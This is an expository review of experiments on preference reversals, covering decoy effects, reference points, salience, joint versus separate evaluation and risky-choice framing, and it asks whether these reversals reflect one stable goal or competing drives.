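Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, consider an agent that estimates the value of each option and judges which option is higher on each feature, both with some error. They show that such an agent does best by letting additional options affect its choice.

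Suppose, as a simplified case, that an option's value is the sum of its scores on two features, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The agent sees only how the options rank on each feature. A beats B on the first feature and B beats A on the second. The higher of two random scores averages 2/3 and the lower averages 1/3, so each option has an expected value of 1. Now add a decoy that A beats on both features and B beats only on the second. The order is A, decoy, B on the first feature and B, A, decoy on the second. Three random scores average 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4 from highest to lowest, so A now has an expected value of 1.25 and B still has 1. A mirror-image decoy, worse than B on both features, would give B 1.25 and A 1. The agent's choice reverses when the decoy changes, even though it always wants the highest total and could not do better with the information it has.

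This defence of reversals depends on where the decoy came from. If an experimenter made the decoy by copying A and making it slightly worse, A's advantage over it is no evidence of how good A is. Participants swayed by such a decoy are using a rule that may work well in ordinary markets but fails in the laboratory.

In *Reference Points as Information*, Dean, Enke and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to reference points, which are familiar outcomes that people use for comparison. They propose that a reference point changes only a person's estimate of how good an outcome is. In prospect theory, a standard account of choices involving gains and losses, it changes how good the outcome is for that person.

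Suppose a shopper is unsure what a lamp would be worth to them. Similar lamps are usually worth about $45 to them, and a close look at this one suggests $55. If the two pieces of information are equally reliable, the shopper estimates $50, with some remaining uncertainty, say a standard deviation of $20. The shopper then thinks of a friend's lamp, which they have used and know would be worth $40 to them, and sees that the new lamp is better. This rules out every value below $40. The remaining values average about $60, which becomes the new estimate.

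The general formula for a favourable comparison is

E = m + σ · φ(t) / Φ(t),  with  t = (m − r) / σ

Here m is the estimate before the comparison, σ is the standard deviation around it, and r is the reference point's known worth. φ(t) is the height of the standard normal curve at t, and Φ(t) is the area under it to the left of t. For an unfavourable comparison, the shopper subtracts σ · φ(−t)/Φ(−t). If the friend's lamp is worth $60 and the new one is worse, the estimate falls to about $40. The same shopper would therefore choose the new lamp over $50 in cash after the first comparison, but choose the cash after the second.

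The effect grows with the shopper's uncertainty about what the lamp is worth to them. With the $40 reference lamp, the comparison adds $10.20 when the standard deviation is $20, $2.90 when it is $10, and about $0.30 when it is $5. If the shopper knows the lamp's value exactly, the comparison adds nothing. Uncertainty about the reference lamp weakens the effect. If its standard deviation were also $20, the comparison would add $8.30 instead of $10.20.

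The model predicts that reference effects disappear when uncertainty does, and experimenters can test this by letting people try a product. Trying it should reduce the effect if the reference point works through information, but there is no obvious reason it would weaken a drive that the reference point activates. Dean and colleagues cite an experiment by Graeber and Enke (2026) in which comparison points had weaker effects when the experimenters reduced uncertainty about the decision. They also cite evidence that investors react more strongly to a company's earnings relative to a reference point when the asset is harder to value. Both findings fit the model, although Dean and colleagues accept that people may also have reference-dependent preferences.

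### Are attention weights drives by another name?

The range formula has the same structure as the drives formula, so a critic could say that a buyer who puts heavy weight on price has an active drive to save money. But the two explanations derive the weights from different information. In the basic attention models, anyone who knows the buyer's fixed values and sensitivity to salience could calculate the weights from the menu. Predicting a drive's activation requires knowing the buyer's history with the cue, such as whether they have usually enjoyed evenings in restaurants.

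An experimenter could test the salience model against the multiple-drives explanation in the wine case by swapping the shop and restaurant prices. The salience model predicts that the buyer will order the shiraz in a restaurant that charges shop prices. If restaurants activate a drive for indulgence, the buyer should still order the syrah there.

The reverse case, in which a shop charges restaurant prices, is harder to interpret. Bordalo and colleagues extend their model to include the prices a buyer expects, so that an unexpected rise draws attention to price. The buyer should therefore choose the shiraz at first and switch to the syrah only after getting used to the higher prices. In *Demand shifts due to salience effects*, Dertwinkel-Kalt, Köhler and colleagues (2017) tested both parts of this prediction in a laboratory where participants bought fast or slow internet access. The results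 supported the salience model, and a taste for luxury acquired in restaurants could hardly explain them. Bushong and colleagues object that the design changed several aspects of the context at once, which makes it impossible to tell which one mattered.

Attention also depends on past experience. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2022), in *Salience*, attribute salience to contrast with the other options, surprise relative to remembered values, and prominence, which includes how easily something comes to mind. Showing that past experience affects choice is therefore not enough to establish a drive, and the experimenter also needs to know what kind of experience had the effect. Surprise at a high price should fade as the buyer sees that price repeatedly, whereas a drive built by reward should grow stronger each time the cue comes before a reward.

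One way to test this would be to show every participant a coloured border equally often, but pair it with winning money for only half of them. Everyone would then choose from the same menu with the border present. Contrast and surprise would be the same for both groups, so a difference in their choices would have to come from the border's earlier pairing with money. The border might still work by drawing the eye, which the experimenter could check by moving it. If participants give more weight to price when the border surrounds the price, and to quality when it surrounds the quality, the border is directing attention. If it favours the same kind of outcome wherever it appears, a drive is the better explanation.

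Bondi and colleagues' results pose some difficulty for a simple drive explanation. The wide range of pay included a £4.80 contract, and seeing it might have aroused a desire for money. But £4.80 was also offered when contracts had two features, and there it made almost no difference unless participants were in a hurry. A defender of drives could reply that unhurried people suppress the desire when the choice is easy, but that extra assumption would need its own test.

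The wine buyer might also enjoy a bargain. The economist Richard Thaler proposed that shoppers get pleasure from a good deal as well as from the product, which comes close to adding a second drive. The salience model includes no such pleasure; a good deal only draws attention to the feature on which the product does well. Asking buyers to state both the price difference and the quality difference before they choose should therefore weaken the reversal if attention caused it, but not if enjoyment of bargains did. Andersson and colleagues' experiments give some support to the attention explanation. The effect of wide ranges diminished when participants had to wait before answering, and when they saw the payments as numbers instead of graphs. A delay might let a drive subside, but it is harder to see why a drive for money would depend on how the payments were displayed.

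## Joint and separate evaluation experiments

A buyer who reads the figures on a label may still not know whether they are good. Hsee (1996) studied this problem in *The Evaluability Hypothesis* by asking 112 students what salary they would offer a programmer who would work in a made-up computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs in the past two years and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and averaged 4.9. Some students saw both candidates, and others saw only one.

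Hsee and colleagues report that when students saw only one candidate, they offered an average of $32,700 to the one with better grades and $26,800 to the experienced one. When they saw both, they offered an average of $31,200 and $33,200, respectively. Most of the change was in the offer to the experienced candidate, which was $6,400 higher when students could compare the two.

Students who saw one candidate also rated how well they understood each figure, from 1 (no idea) to 4 (a clear idea). The average was 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for the number of programs. This suggests that students did not know 70 programs was a lot until they saw a candidate with 10. Explaining the result with drives would mean supposing that seeing one candidate triggers a desire for good grades while seeing two triggers a desire for experience, which seems far-fetched.

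### The evaluability hypothesis

The explanation that Hsee and colleagues develop starts with a single feature. Two business school applicants differ only in their scores on the GMAT, an admission test. One scored 610 and the other 590. An evaluator who sees both needs to know only that higher scores are better. An evaluator who sees one applicant needs to know more:

- With no other knowledge of the test, they will rate either score as roughly neutral, so the difference between 610 and 590 has no effect.
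- If they know that the average is 600, then 610 seems good and 590 seems bad. If they know that it is 500, both seem good.
- If they know the lowest and highest scores, they will rate 610 above 590, and the gap will be larger if scores run from 550 to 650 than if they run from 400 to 800.

A feature is easy to evaluate if people know enough about it to judge an option on its own, and hard to evaluate if they don't. When one option is better on a hard feature and the other is better on an easy one, the hard feature barely affects the ratings in separate evaluation, so the option with the better easy feature is rated higher. In joint evaluation, people can see which option is better on the hard feature, so that feature has more influence. The easy feature gains little from the comparison because people could already judge it. If the shift is large enough, the preference reverses.

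The hypothesis also predicts that the option that is better on the hard-to-evaluate feature should do better in joint evaluation than in separate evaluation, so a reversal in the other direction would count against it. The employer has the same goal in both evaluations but, unlike the wine buyer in the salience model, learns something new from seeing the second candidate.

### When less is better

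Each candidate in the programmer experiment had an advantage, but Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, showed that people can also place a higher value on an option that is simply worse. In one experiment, students imagined getting a goodbye present from a friend. Some read about a $45 wool scarf from a shop whose scarves cost $5 to $50, and others about a $55 wool coat from a shop whose coats cost $50 to $500. On a scale from 0 to 6, they rated the friend's generosity 5.63 for the scarf and 5.00 for the coat. The students apparently compared each present with others of its kind, and so gave more credit for an expensive scarf than for a cheap coat.

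Two other experiments compared separate and joint evaluation. In one, a vendor served 8 ounces of ice cream in a 10-ounce cup, while another heaped 7 ounces into a 5-ounce cup. In the other, a clearance sale offered either a dinnerware set of 24 intact pieces or a 40-piece set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and nine broken ones. The table gives the average salaries and prices that students were willing to pay.

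| Options | Separate evaluation | Joint evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer with 70 programs, grades 3.0 | $26,800 | $33,200 |
| Programmer with 10 programs, grades 4.9 | $32,700 | $31,200 |
| 8 oz of ice cream, underfilled cup | $1.66 | $1.85 |
| 7 oz of ice cream, overfilled cup | $2.26 | $1.56 |
| Dinnerware, 31 intact pieces and 9 broken | $23.25 | $32.03 |
| Dinnerware, 24 intact pieces | $32.69 | $29.70 |

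The ice cream result is particularly hard to explain with drives for outcomes, because the size of the cup does not affect what the customer eats. Hsee points out that students who saw only one serving did not know a larger one existed, so they did not knowingly prefer less ice cream. He also expected people in the ice cream business to value the larger serving more even in separate evaluation, because they know what 8 ounces is worth.

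Conversable Economist's *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018), a blog post about a paper by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, describes a study of baseball card traders. One package held ten valuable cards, and the other held the same plus three less valuable ones. Inexperienced traders would pay more for the smaller package in separate evaluation and more for the larger one in joint evaluation. Experienced traders reversed too, but less sharply, which suggests that knowledge weakened the effect. The remaining reversal may have another cause, unless the experienced traders were also unsure of the prices.

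### Replications

Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, repeated the scarf, ice cream and dinnerware experiments with 403 participants. In separate evaluation, the worse option received the higher average in all three experiments. The difference between the two averages, divided by a standard deviation, was 0.99 for the scarf (0.70 in the original), 0.32 for the ice cream (0.74) and 0.76 for the dinnerware (0.97).

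The results for joint evaluation were weaker. Participants still valued the larger serving of ice cream more, with an effect of 0.33. The effect for the larger dinnerware set was only 0.09, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.23. The original effects were 0.92 and 0.37, but the replication used a different standard deviation here, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Participants who saw both dinnerware sets may therefore have had no preference on average, even though one set contained everything in the other plus seven more usable pieces.

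A member of the replication team discussed this problem at a meeting of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science. The abstract, *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), suggests that the proposed mechanism may be wrong, since the surprising half of the result held up better than the obvious half. This worry is reasonable for the dinnerware. If the only problem in separate evaluation is that people can't tell whether 31 intact pieces is a lot, seeing the smaller set should solve it. But people may dislike owning broken crockery, or suspect that a set with nine broken pieces has hidden cracks in the others. Either could lower the price of the larger set in both modes, but only the dislike could be a drive, since the suspicion is a belief.

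The programmers' reversal also did not recur when Wong and Feldman (2025), in *Choice Bracketing revisited*, repeated the experiment as one of seven given to 896 Americans. The candidate with better grades was offered about $10,500 more in separate evaluation and still about $1,000 more in joint evaluation. As in the original, almost all of the change came from higher offers to the experienced candidate. Wong and Feldman kept the five-point grade scale, which may have confused participants used to a four-point one, but they thought it more likely that employers' preferences had changed since the 1990s. The original difference in joint evaluation was not statistically significant either, so the most reliably reproduced finding is a shift between the two modes. Whether the shift is large enough to reverse the ranking depends on how close the options were to begin with.

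### Giving one person's beliefs to another

If unfamiliar features cause the shift, the beliefs people form from the options in front of them should be enough to produce it. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie tested this in 2014 using a yoked design with two groups of participants. As McKenzie and colleagues describe the experiment, the made-up language was now called YT. One candidate had written 10 programs and had a grade average of 3.8, and the other had written 70 and had an average of 3.1.

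Students in the first group saw either of two candidates or both, and proposed salaries. They also estimated the low, average and high numbers of YT programs among everyone competing for the job. Their estimates were skewed towards the numbers they had just seen, and so differed greatly depending on which candidates they saw.

Each person in the second group read one first-group student's estimates as background and then proposed a salary for a single candidate. Although nobody in this group compared two candidates, the proposed salaries showed the same reversal. They were higher for the experienced candidate than for the other when the background came from students who had seen both candidates, and lower when it came from students who had seen only one.

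Some invented numbers show how this can happen with one fixed goal. Suppose an employer starts at $30,000, adds $2,000 for the better grades or subtracts $2,000 for the worse ones, and then adds or subtracts $100 for each program above or below the typical number. An employer who sees only the candidate with 10 programs, who has the better grades, guesses that 12 is typical and offers $31,800. One who sees only the candidate with 70 guesses that 80 is typical and offers $27,000. An employer who sees both guesses 45, and offers $28,500 to the first candidate and $30,500 to the second. All three use the same rule for setting salaries and differ only in their guess at the typical number. An employer who sees only the candidate with 70 programs, but reads that 45 is typical, will also offer $30,500.

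A pattern like this passes the dynamic test of consistency, and McKenzie and colleagues call it *dynamically coherent*. In symbols, let b(c) be the belief that context c produces, and let v(x, b) be how a person with belief b values option x in a neutral context. The reversal is dynamically coherent if

V(x, c) = v(x, b(c))

for every option and context. The first group supplies V and b, and the second group supplies v. If context had activated a drive and left beliefs alone, the second group would have shown no reversal.

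Sher and McKenzie conclude that people in these experiments are responding sensibly to different information, not reversing a preference. They present this as an alternative to the view that people weight features inconsistently between joint and separate evaluation. Their account and the evaluability hypothesis both fit the single-goal reading, and they are more similar than this contrast suggests, since the evaluability hypothesis also implies that a hard-to-evaluate feature will start to matter once people learn what is typical.

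The idea that people learn from the options on offer also led to a successful new prediction. Müller-Trede, Sher and McKenzie (2015) invented three sound systems with three made-up features. System A beat B on two features, B beat C on two, and C beat A on two. A person who knows nothing about the features, and has forgotten the earlier pairs, can reasonably choose A over B, B over C and C over A. A third of participants showed statistically significant cycles of this kind.

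### What the yoked design leaves open

The second group's results show that beliefs are sufficient to produce the reversal, but not that they were the only cause in the first group. A comparison could change an employer's estimate of typical experience and also arouse a competitive wish to hire the most experienced person available. The second group would reverse whether or not that wish also influenced the first.

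Comparing the size of the reversal in the two groups helps somewhat. If the second group's reversal were much smaller, something besides the measured beliefs would probably be contributing. But equal sizes would not rule this out, because the second group read definite figures, while the first group may have had only a vague impression until the experimenters asked for numbers. A definite figure could affect salaries more than a vague impression does, and so make up for a missing drive.

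In an experiment on decoys that McKenzie and colleagues also describe, Drazen Prelec and co-authors (1997) asked participants how their tastes compared with other people's and how good each product on a menu was relative to the market. From these answers they calculated how much a third product should affect each choice. When participants made the choices a week later, the actual effects were somewhat larger than calculated. Beliefs accounted for most of the effect, and the rest could have come from attention, drives or errors in measuring the beliefs.

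A stronger test would also tell all participants the true distribution of YT experience before showing them any candidates. Researchers have done something similar with positive and negative descriptions, and it weakened the effect.

The made-up features also limit what the experiment can show about drives. Nobody has a history of reward with YT programs, so a drive of the kind shard theory describes has had no chance to form around them. The yoked design has therefore succeeded in a case where drives were unlikely from the start.

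### Dolphins, unequal pay and the "want" self

The multiple-drives explanation seems more plausible when one option stirs strong feelings. Conversable Economist describes a study of two causes, protecting dolphin breeding grounds and improving the detection of skin cancer in farm workers. People who considered one cause at a time expected more satisfaction from giving to the dolphins. People who considered both expected much more satisfaction from helping the farm workers, and would pay far more to do so. On a multiple-drives reading, the dolphin appeal activates affection for animals, and concern for human health outweighs it only when people consider the two causes together.

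As with the scarf and the coat, people may instead be judging each cause against others in its category. Dolphins rank high among animals, while skin cancer in farm workers may seem minor among human illnesses. "Very satisfying" would then mean very satisfying for an animal cause. If so, the effect should be stronger in ratings than in the amounts people would pay, because a dollar means the same in both categories. The results for separate evaluation fit this prediction, since people would pay about the same for either cause despite the difference in expected satisfaction.

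Max Bazerman and co-authors proposed a more general motive explanation in 1998. They described each person as having a "want" self, which reacts emotionally, and a "should" self, which reasons about what would be best. The want self tends to prevail in separate evaluation and the should self in joint evaluation. This is a two-drive version of the multiple-drives reading, in which the mode of evaluation changes the strength of the drives.

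Their best-known cases involve unequal pay. In a 1994 experiment that Hsee describes, business students judged job offers. Some companies offered a higher salary but paid similar people even more, while others offered a lower salary and paid similar people the same. Students found the higher, unequal salary less acceptable than the lower, equal one when they judged offers one at a time, but more acceptable when they compared them. On the want/should account, students respond to their resentment of unequal pay until comparing offers makes them think about the money. The evaluability hypothesis attributes the same result to the fact that unequal pay is easy to recognize, while a salary is hard to judge without another to compare it with. Hsee adds that fairness has practical consequences, such as for a person's future standing in the company, so even a student who cares only about their career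 has reason to consider it.

Evidence about how people think in joint and separate evaluation fits both accounts. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* (2025) cites studies in which joint evaluation took longer and involved less emotional and more quantitative reasoning. A should self might reason this way, but people might also do so because they have two sets of numbers to compare.

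Charitable giving provides a better contrast between the evaluability and want/should accounts. *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* (2014) describes an experiment in which one charity was more effective and the other spent a smaller share on overheads. People who saw only one charity gave about 60% more if it was the one with low overheads, but people who saw both gave about three times as much to the more effective one. Evaluability explains this easily if people find an overhead percentage easier to judge alone than a charity's effectiveness. The want/should account explains it only if people have an emotional want for low overheads, which seems implausible.

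To separate the accounts, experimenters would need options whose emotional feature is hard to evaluate and whose sensible feature is easy to evaluate. The want/should account predicts that the emotional option will do better in separate evaluation than in joint evaluation, and the evaluability hypothesis predicts the opposite. Experimenters would also need to ask people outside the experiment beforehand which option they want and which they should choose. Otherwise the labels are too flexible, since many people would say that an equal split is what they should accept rather than what they want.

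McKenzie and colleagues describe no yoked test of the dolphin or job-offer cases. For the job offers, one group could see either one offer or both, then estimate typical salaries and how the companies treat their staff. A second group could judge a single offer, given those estimates. The dolphin case is harder because it is unclear which beliefs to pass from the first group to the second. The first group might estimate how much good a typical charity does, or how serious each problem is. If the second group still favoured the dolphins whatever estimates they received, then seeing the farm workers' appeal itself would seem to be necessary to reduce the dolphins' lead. That would be some evidence for a drive, although attention or an unmeasured belief could have the same effect.

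### Which mode to trust

Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, argues that neither joint nor separate evaluation is reliable in general as a guide to what people really want, even though joint evaluation gives them more information. In separate evaluation, people may overlook something important because they can't judge it. In joint evaluation, they may give too much weight to a difference that is easy to see but will hardly affect their lives.

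Sunstein gives the example of two CD changers, one that holds 5 discs and has 0.003% sound distortion, and one that holds 20 discs and has 0.01%. People pay more for the 20-disc changer in separate evaluation and more for the low-distortion one in joint evaluation, although most of them don't know whether they could hear the difference in distortion. A seller can exploit separate evaluation by showing a product alone and emphasizing its most easily judged strength, or exploit joint evaluation by arranging a comparison on a feature that sounds important.

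Sunstein concludes that whether joint or separate evaluation is better depends on the purpose, such as making consumers better off, preventing discrimination or setting penalties that deter. Hsee similarly argues that separate evaluation may better predict how much people will enjoy a product, since they usually use it without its rival beside them, even when joint evaluation better identifies the more valuable product. For example, a critic who compares two drafts of a novel might recommend the one that readers would enjoy less, because readers will see only one draft.

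McKenzie and colleagues think the important question is whether the options shown are representative. Seeing two candidates helps an employer if both are typical of the applicants, but misleads the employer if one is an outlier. They suggest telling people what is typical, so that people don't have to guess it from the options they happen to see.

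## Gain and loss framing experiments

An employer who sees a second candidate learns something new, but it is less clear what people learn when only the wording of the options changes. The best-known framing experiment is the disease problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. Participants imagined that the US was preparing for an unusual disease that would probably kill 600 people, and chose between two programs to fight it. One group read about the programs' outcomes in terms of lives saved, and the other in terms of deaths.

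| Wording | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | Program A: "200 people will be saved" (72% chose this) | Program B: "600 people will be saved" with probability 1/3, "no people will be saved" with probability 2/3 (28%) |
| Deaths | Program C: "400 people will die" (22%) | Program D: "nobody will die" with probability 1/3, "600 people will die" with probability 2/3 (78%) |

If 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, so A and C appear to be the same program, and so do B and D. All four programs save 200 people on average.

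### One value function, two reference points

Tversky and Kahneman explained the result with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Leaving out the theory's adjustment of probabilities, the value of an option is

V = Σ p · v(x − r)

where p is the probability of an outcome, x is the number of survivors, and r is the number of survivors the person takes as a starting point. The word "saved" suggests that everyone would otherwise die, so r is 0 and 200 survivors are a gain of 200. The word "die" suggests a starting point at which everyone is alive, so r is 600 and the same 200 survivors are a loss of 400.

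The function v gives the value of a gain or loss z. With the standard estimates that Kühberger (2023) reports in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, it is

v(z) = z^0.88 for gains  and  v(z) = −2.25 · (−z)^0.88 for losses

Program A is then worth 106, while B is worth a third of 278, or 93, so people choose A. Program C is worth −439, while D is worth two-thirds of −627, or −418, so people choose D. The preference reverses because the exponent is below 1, which makes saving 600 people worth less than three times as much as saving 200, and 600 deaths less than one and a half times as bad as 400. The factor of 2.25 makes losses weigh more than gains, but it applies equally to C and D, so it doesn't affect the choice between them.

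Prospect theory uses the same function v for both wordings, so it can explain the reversal without a second drive. But it is not a strict single-goal explanation, because the value of 200 survivors changes from 106 to −439 when the outcome is described as 400 deaths, although nobody has learned anything new about the disease. It is most like the attention models, in which a fixed rule gives different answers when people compare the options with something else.

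A reference point can also move without any change in wording. Kühberger describes an experiment in which Marsh and Kacelnik (2002) trained starlings to expect either one or seven food pellets. The birds then chose between a guaranteed four pellets and an even chance of two or six. Like people, they were more inclined to gamble when the options fell short of what they expected. Explanations that depend on how people understand sentences therefore can't account for every effect of this type.

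### How many people reverse

The effect of wording on risky choices is one of the more reliable findings in psychology. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations, and a 2018 update that corrected for publication bias found 0.52. Many Labs, a replication project that reported its results whether or not they were significant, found 0.60. *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* (Rachev, Han and colleagues, 2021) analysed answers from 88,181 people in 47 countries and found a larger effect than Many Labs had.

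Most people probably do not reverse their choice when the wording changes. In a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies similar to the disease problem, 63% chose the certain option when it was described as a gain and 41% when it was described as a loss. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least 22% of people would have chosen differently under the other wording, but the rest may have had the same preference under both.

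Asking the same people both questions gives a more direct estimate of how many switch. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that did this. Among the 53% of participants who passed a difficult comprehension question, 71% chose the certain option under the "saved" wording and 55% under the "die" wording. About a fifth of this group switched in the usual direction, though some participants may have remembered their first answer and tried to be consistent.

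### "At least 200 people will be saved"

The two certain options are equivalent only if people read the numbers as exact. Someone who hears that 200 people will be saved may think some of the other 400 could survive too, and expect, say, 250 survivors from Program A. If they take "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, they might expect 450 deaths from Program C, leaving 150 survivors. Both gambles save 200 people on average, so a person who only wanted to save as many lives as possible would then choose A over B and D over C.

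The psychologist David Mandel tested this by asking people how they understood the numbers. In one of his 2014 experiments, which replaced the disease with a war, 64% said they had read the number in the certain option as "at least", 30% as "exactly" and 6% as "at most". Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, reports that the wording affected only the choices of people who read it as "at least". When he stated both the number saved and the number not saved in the certain option, only 24% read the numbers as "at least", and the framing effect disappeared.

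However, participants reported their interpretations after choosing, so some may have picked the interpretation that justified their choice. Adding "exactly" to the options avoids this problem. When Mandel did so, 59% chose to save exactly 200 people and 43% chose to let exactly 400 die, compared with 58% and 26% under the original wording. The gap halved, but the reduction was not statistically significant with about 38 people in each group.

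In the blog post *Exactly*, the psychologists Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson, writing as Joe and Leif (2013), repeated the experiment with about 98 people in each group and found a strong framing effect even with the word "exactly" added. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had also been using "exactly" in a class demonstration, where, over two years, 63% of his students chose to save exactly 200 people and 25% chose to let exactly 400 die. Mandel welcomed the replication but published a reply to it. McKenzie and colleagues raise another difficulty, that framing effects also occur with monetary gambles, where it is implausible to read a certain $200 as at least $200.

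In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) asked 1,697 Americans to make four choices each, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. The descriptions mentioned the good part of each option, the bad part or both. The table shows some of the results, using the numbers from the disease problem.

| Certain option | Gamble | Chose the gamble |
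|---|---|---|
| 200 saved | 1/3 chance 600 saved, 2/3 chance none saved | 23.8% |
| 400 die | 1/3 chance none die, 2/3 chance 600 die | 47.5% |
| 200 saved and 400 not saved | 1/3 chance 600 saved, 2/3 chance none saved | 25.0% |
| 400 die and 200 do not die | 1/3 chance none die, 2/3 chance 600 die | 34.9% |
| 400 not saved | 1/3 chance 600 saved | 62.0% |
| 200 do not die | 2/3 chance 600 die | 20.7% |

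Complete descriptions reduced the effect from about 24 percentage points to 10. Earlier studies may have missed the remaining effect because they usually had fewer than 100 people in the relevant groups. In the last two rows, the "saved" wording mentions only the bad part of the certain option and the "die" wording mentions only the good part, and the usual effect reverses. People's choices therefore depend heavily on which part of an option they hear about, as well as on whether they read "saved" or "die".

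The "at least" interpretation can explain much of this pattern, but so can a rival account in which people like options described in good terms and dislike those described in bad terms, whatever they think the numbers mean. DeKay shows that simple versions of the two accounts make identical predictions for all 18 combinations of wording in the experiment. The first account depends on a belief about how many people will survive, while the second could describe a drive that responds to words such as "die". Distinguishing them would require other evidence, such as people's estimates of the number of survivors.

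Neither simple version predicts an effect when the descriptions are complete. DeKay could account for the effect by assuming that "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved", and that "200 people will not die" sounds less good than "no people will die". The certain option then has a slight advantage under the "saved" wording and a slight disadvantage under the "die" wording. DeKay added this assumption after planning the study, but it also improved predictions for an earlier experiment. The assumption concerns how people evaluate phrases and doesn't settle whether their goal stays the same.

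### What a speaker's choice of words reveals

A frame can also convey information when everyone agrees on the exact numbers. For example, Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson reported in 2003 that people tend to call a container half empty if it used to be full.

Wording can also reveal a speaker's opinion. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, people playing managers gave more money to a research team described as having 30 successes in 50 projects than to one described as having 20 failures in 50. Sher and McKenzie (2006) asked why a speaker might choose one description over the other. They told participants that a team was either very impressive or very unimpressive and asked them to describe its record to a manager. Participants were more likely to mention the number of successes if the team was impressive. A manager who hears about successes therefore has some reason to think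 well of the team.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the inference a listener should make. Suppose half of all new treatments are better than the usual one, and doctors quote the survival rate for 80% of the better treatments but only 40% of the others. A patient who hears a survival rate should then put the probability that the treatment is better at

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.67

If the doctor quotes the mortality rate instead, the probability falls to 0.25. This invented example shows how logically equivalent descriptions can justify very different beliefs.

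Lim Leong and co-authors (2017) tested whether such beliefs are enough to change people's evaluations. Their first group read about either the shots a basketball player made or the shots he missed, and then estimated the average player's performance. People who read about shots made gave lower estimates. In a yoked design, each person in a second group received one of these estimates and a neutral description of the player. People in this group rated the player more highly when the estimate they received came from someone who had read about shots made. Beliefs about other players were therefore enough to reproduce the framing effect.

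This is good evidence for the single-goal reading of attribute framing, in which the wording describes one feature of one thing. Kühberger adds that the effect shrinks or disappears when people can try the product, as it should if they had been using the wording to make up for missing information. But the evidence does not easily extend to the disease problem. Both options in that problem have the same frame, so the frame would have to convey something that favours one option over the other. McKenzie and colleagues, two of whom developed the information account, say that nobody has established that frames do this in risky choices.

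An experimenter could test the information account by telling participants that a coin toss determined the wording. Those who believed this would have no reason to infer the speaker's opinion or reference point from the wording. A framing effect based on such inferences should then disappear, while dread caused by the word "die" should persist.

### Promotion, prevention and dread

On a motive account, the wording also changes what people are trying to achieve. The psychologist Tory Higgins distinguishes promotion goals, which concern gaining something good, from prevention goals, which concern avoiding something bad. The disease problem would be a clear case of two drives if "saved" activated promotion and "die" activated prevention.

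The main motive theories can explain the reversal with one motive that stays the same under both wordings. In Sandra Schneider's 1992 model, a person who seeks security takes the certain gain because it is safe and rejects the certain loss because it is unacceptable. A person who seeks the best possible outcome would gamble under either wording. If "saved" activated that second motive, people should gamble more, but they gamble less. In a later model by Kühberger and a co-author, a constant prevention focus makes people avoid certain deaths when the options are losses and has little influence when the options are gains.

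A more promising drive explanation is that "400 people will die" arouses dread, and people gamble to escape the certainty of those deaths. When Kühberger and another co-author asked people to evaluate each option separately, the wording affected how they rated the certain option but had little effect on how they rated the gamble. Dread of certain deaths would explain this, but so would the "at least" interpretation if people apply it mainly to certain options.

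Rachev and colleagues found that the framing effect was stronger among people who reported more stress or more concern about the coronavirus. This seems to support dread as the explanation, but under the theory they were testing, anxiety also makes people more sensitive to contextual cues, which would be an effect on attention. Contrary to the theory's predictions, stressed people were not more averse to risk overall. Researchers using brain imaging to look for an emotional response in the amygdala have also found conflicting results.

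Goal framing tests more directly whether wording activates promotion or prevention goals. In these experiments, a message stresses either the benefits of doing something, such as having a cancer test, or the harm of not doing it. Kühberger reports that meta-analyses find very small and mostly insignificant effects, of about 0.10 standard deviations in earlier work. An analysis of 24 randomized trials on cancer prevention and detection found that messages about losses somewhat increased detection behaviour in the short run, but did not change attitudes or intentions. The messages may have failed to activate the goals, but these results only weakly support the view that a few words can switch people from one powerful motive to another.

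### Different reasons for the same act

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that a framing effect can be rational even if the person knows that both descriptions refer to the same thing and learns nothing from either. His example is Agamemnon, the Greek commander who must decide whether to sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. Killing her would be both obeying Artemis and murdering his child. Each description draws attention to a real reason, and Agamemnon can value the act differently under each without making a factual mistake.

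McKenzie and colleagues represent a conflict in a person's preferences with two rankings, one placing option a above option b and the other placing b above a. The person has no principle for deciding between them, so a change of frame may lead the person to switch rankings. This account is close to the multiple-drives reading. Bermúdez would add that both rankings express values the person endorses, which need not be true of a drive such as a craving for alcohol.

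Kühberger objects that this argument is much less convincing for equivalent numerical descriptions. It is hard to name a reason for a project that someone would have after hearing it has a 70% chance of success but not after hearing it has a 30% chance of failure. Bermúdez himself applies the idea to self-control, fairness and cooperation, not to simple risky choices. It is also unclear why Agamemnon, once he has considered both descriptions, shouldn't weigh both reasons together, whichever description he heard last.

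A defender can reply that sometimes no exact weighing exists. McKenzie and colleagues describe someone who cares between two and three times as much about the first feature of an option as about the second. For this person, an option scoring 5 on both features beats one scoring 4 and 6 at any weight in that range. But if the second option scores 4 and 7.5, it wins when the weight is 2 and loses when it is 3. The person's values don't rank these two options, so choosing differently on different days need not be a mistake. Vague values explain why either choice is permissible, but not why the word "die" so consistently makes people more willing to gamble. Explaining that still requires some effect of the wording on beliefs, attention or motives.

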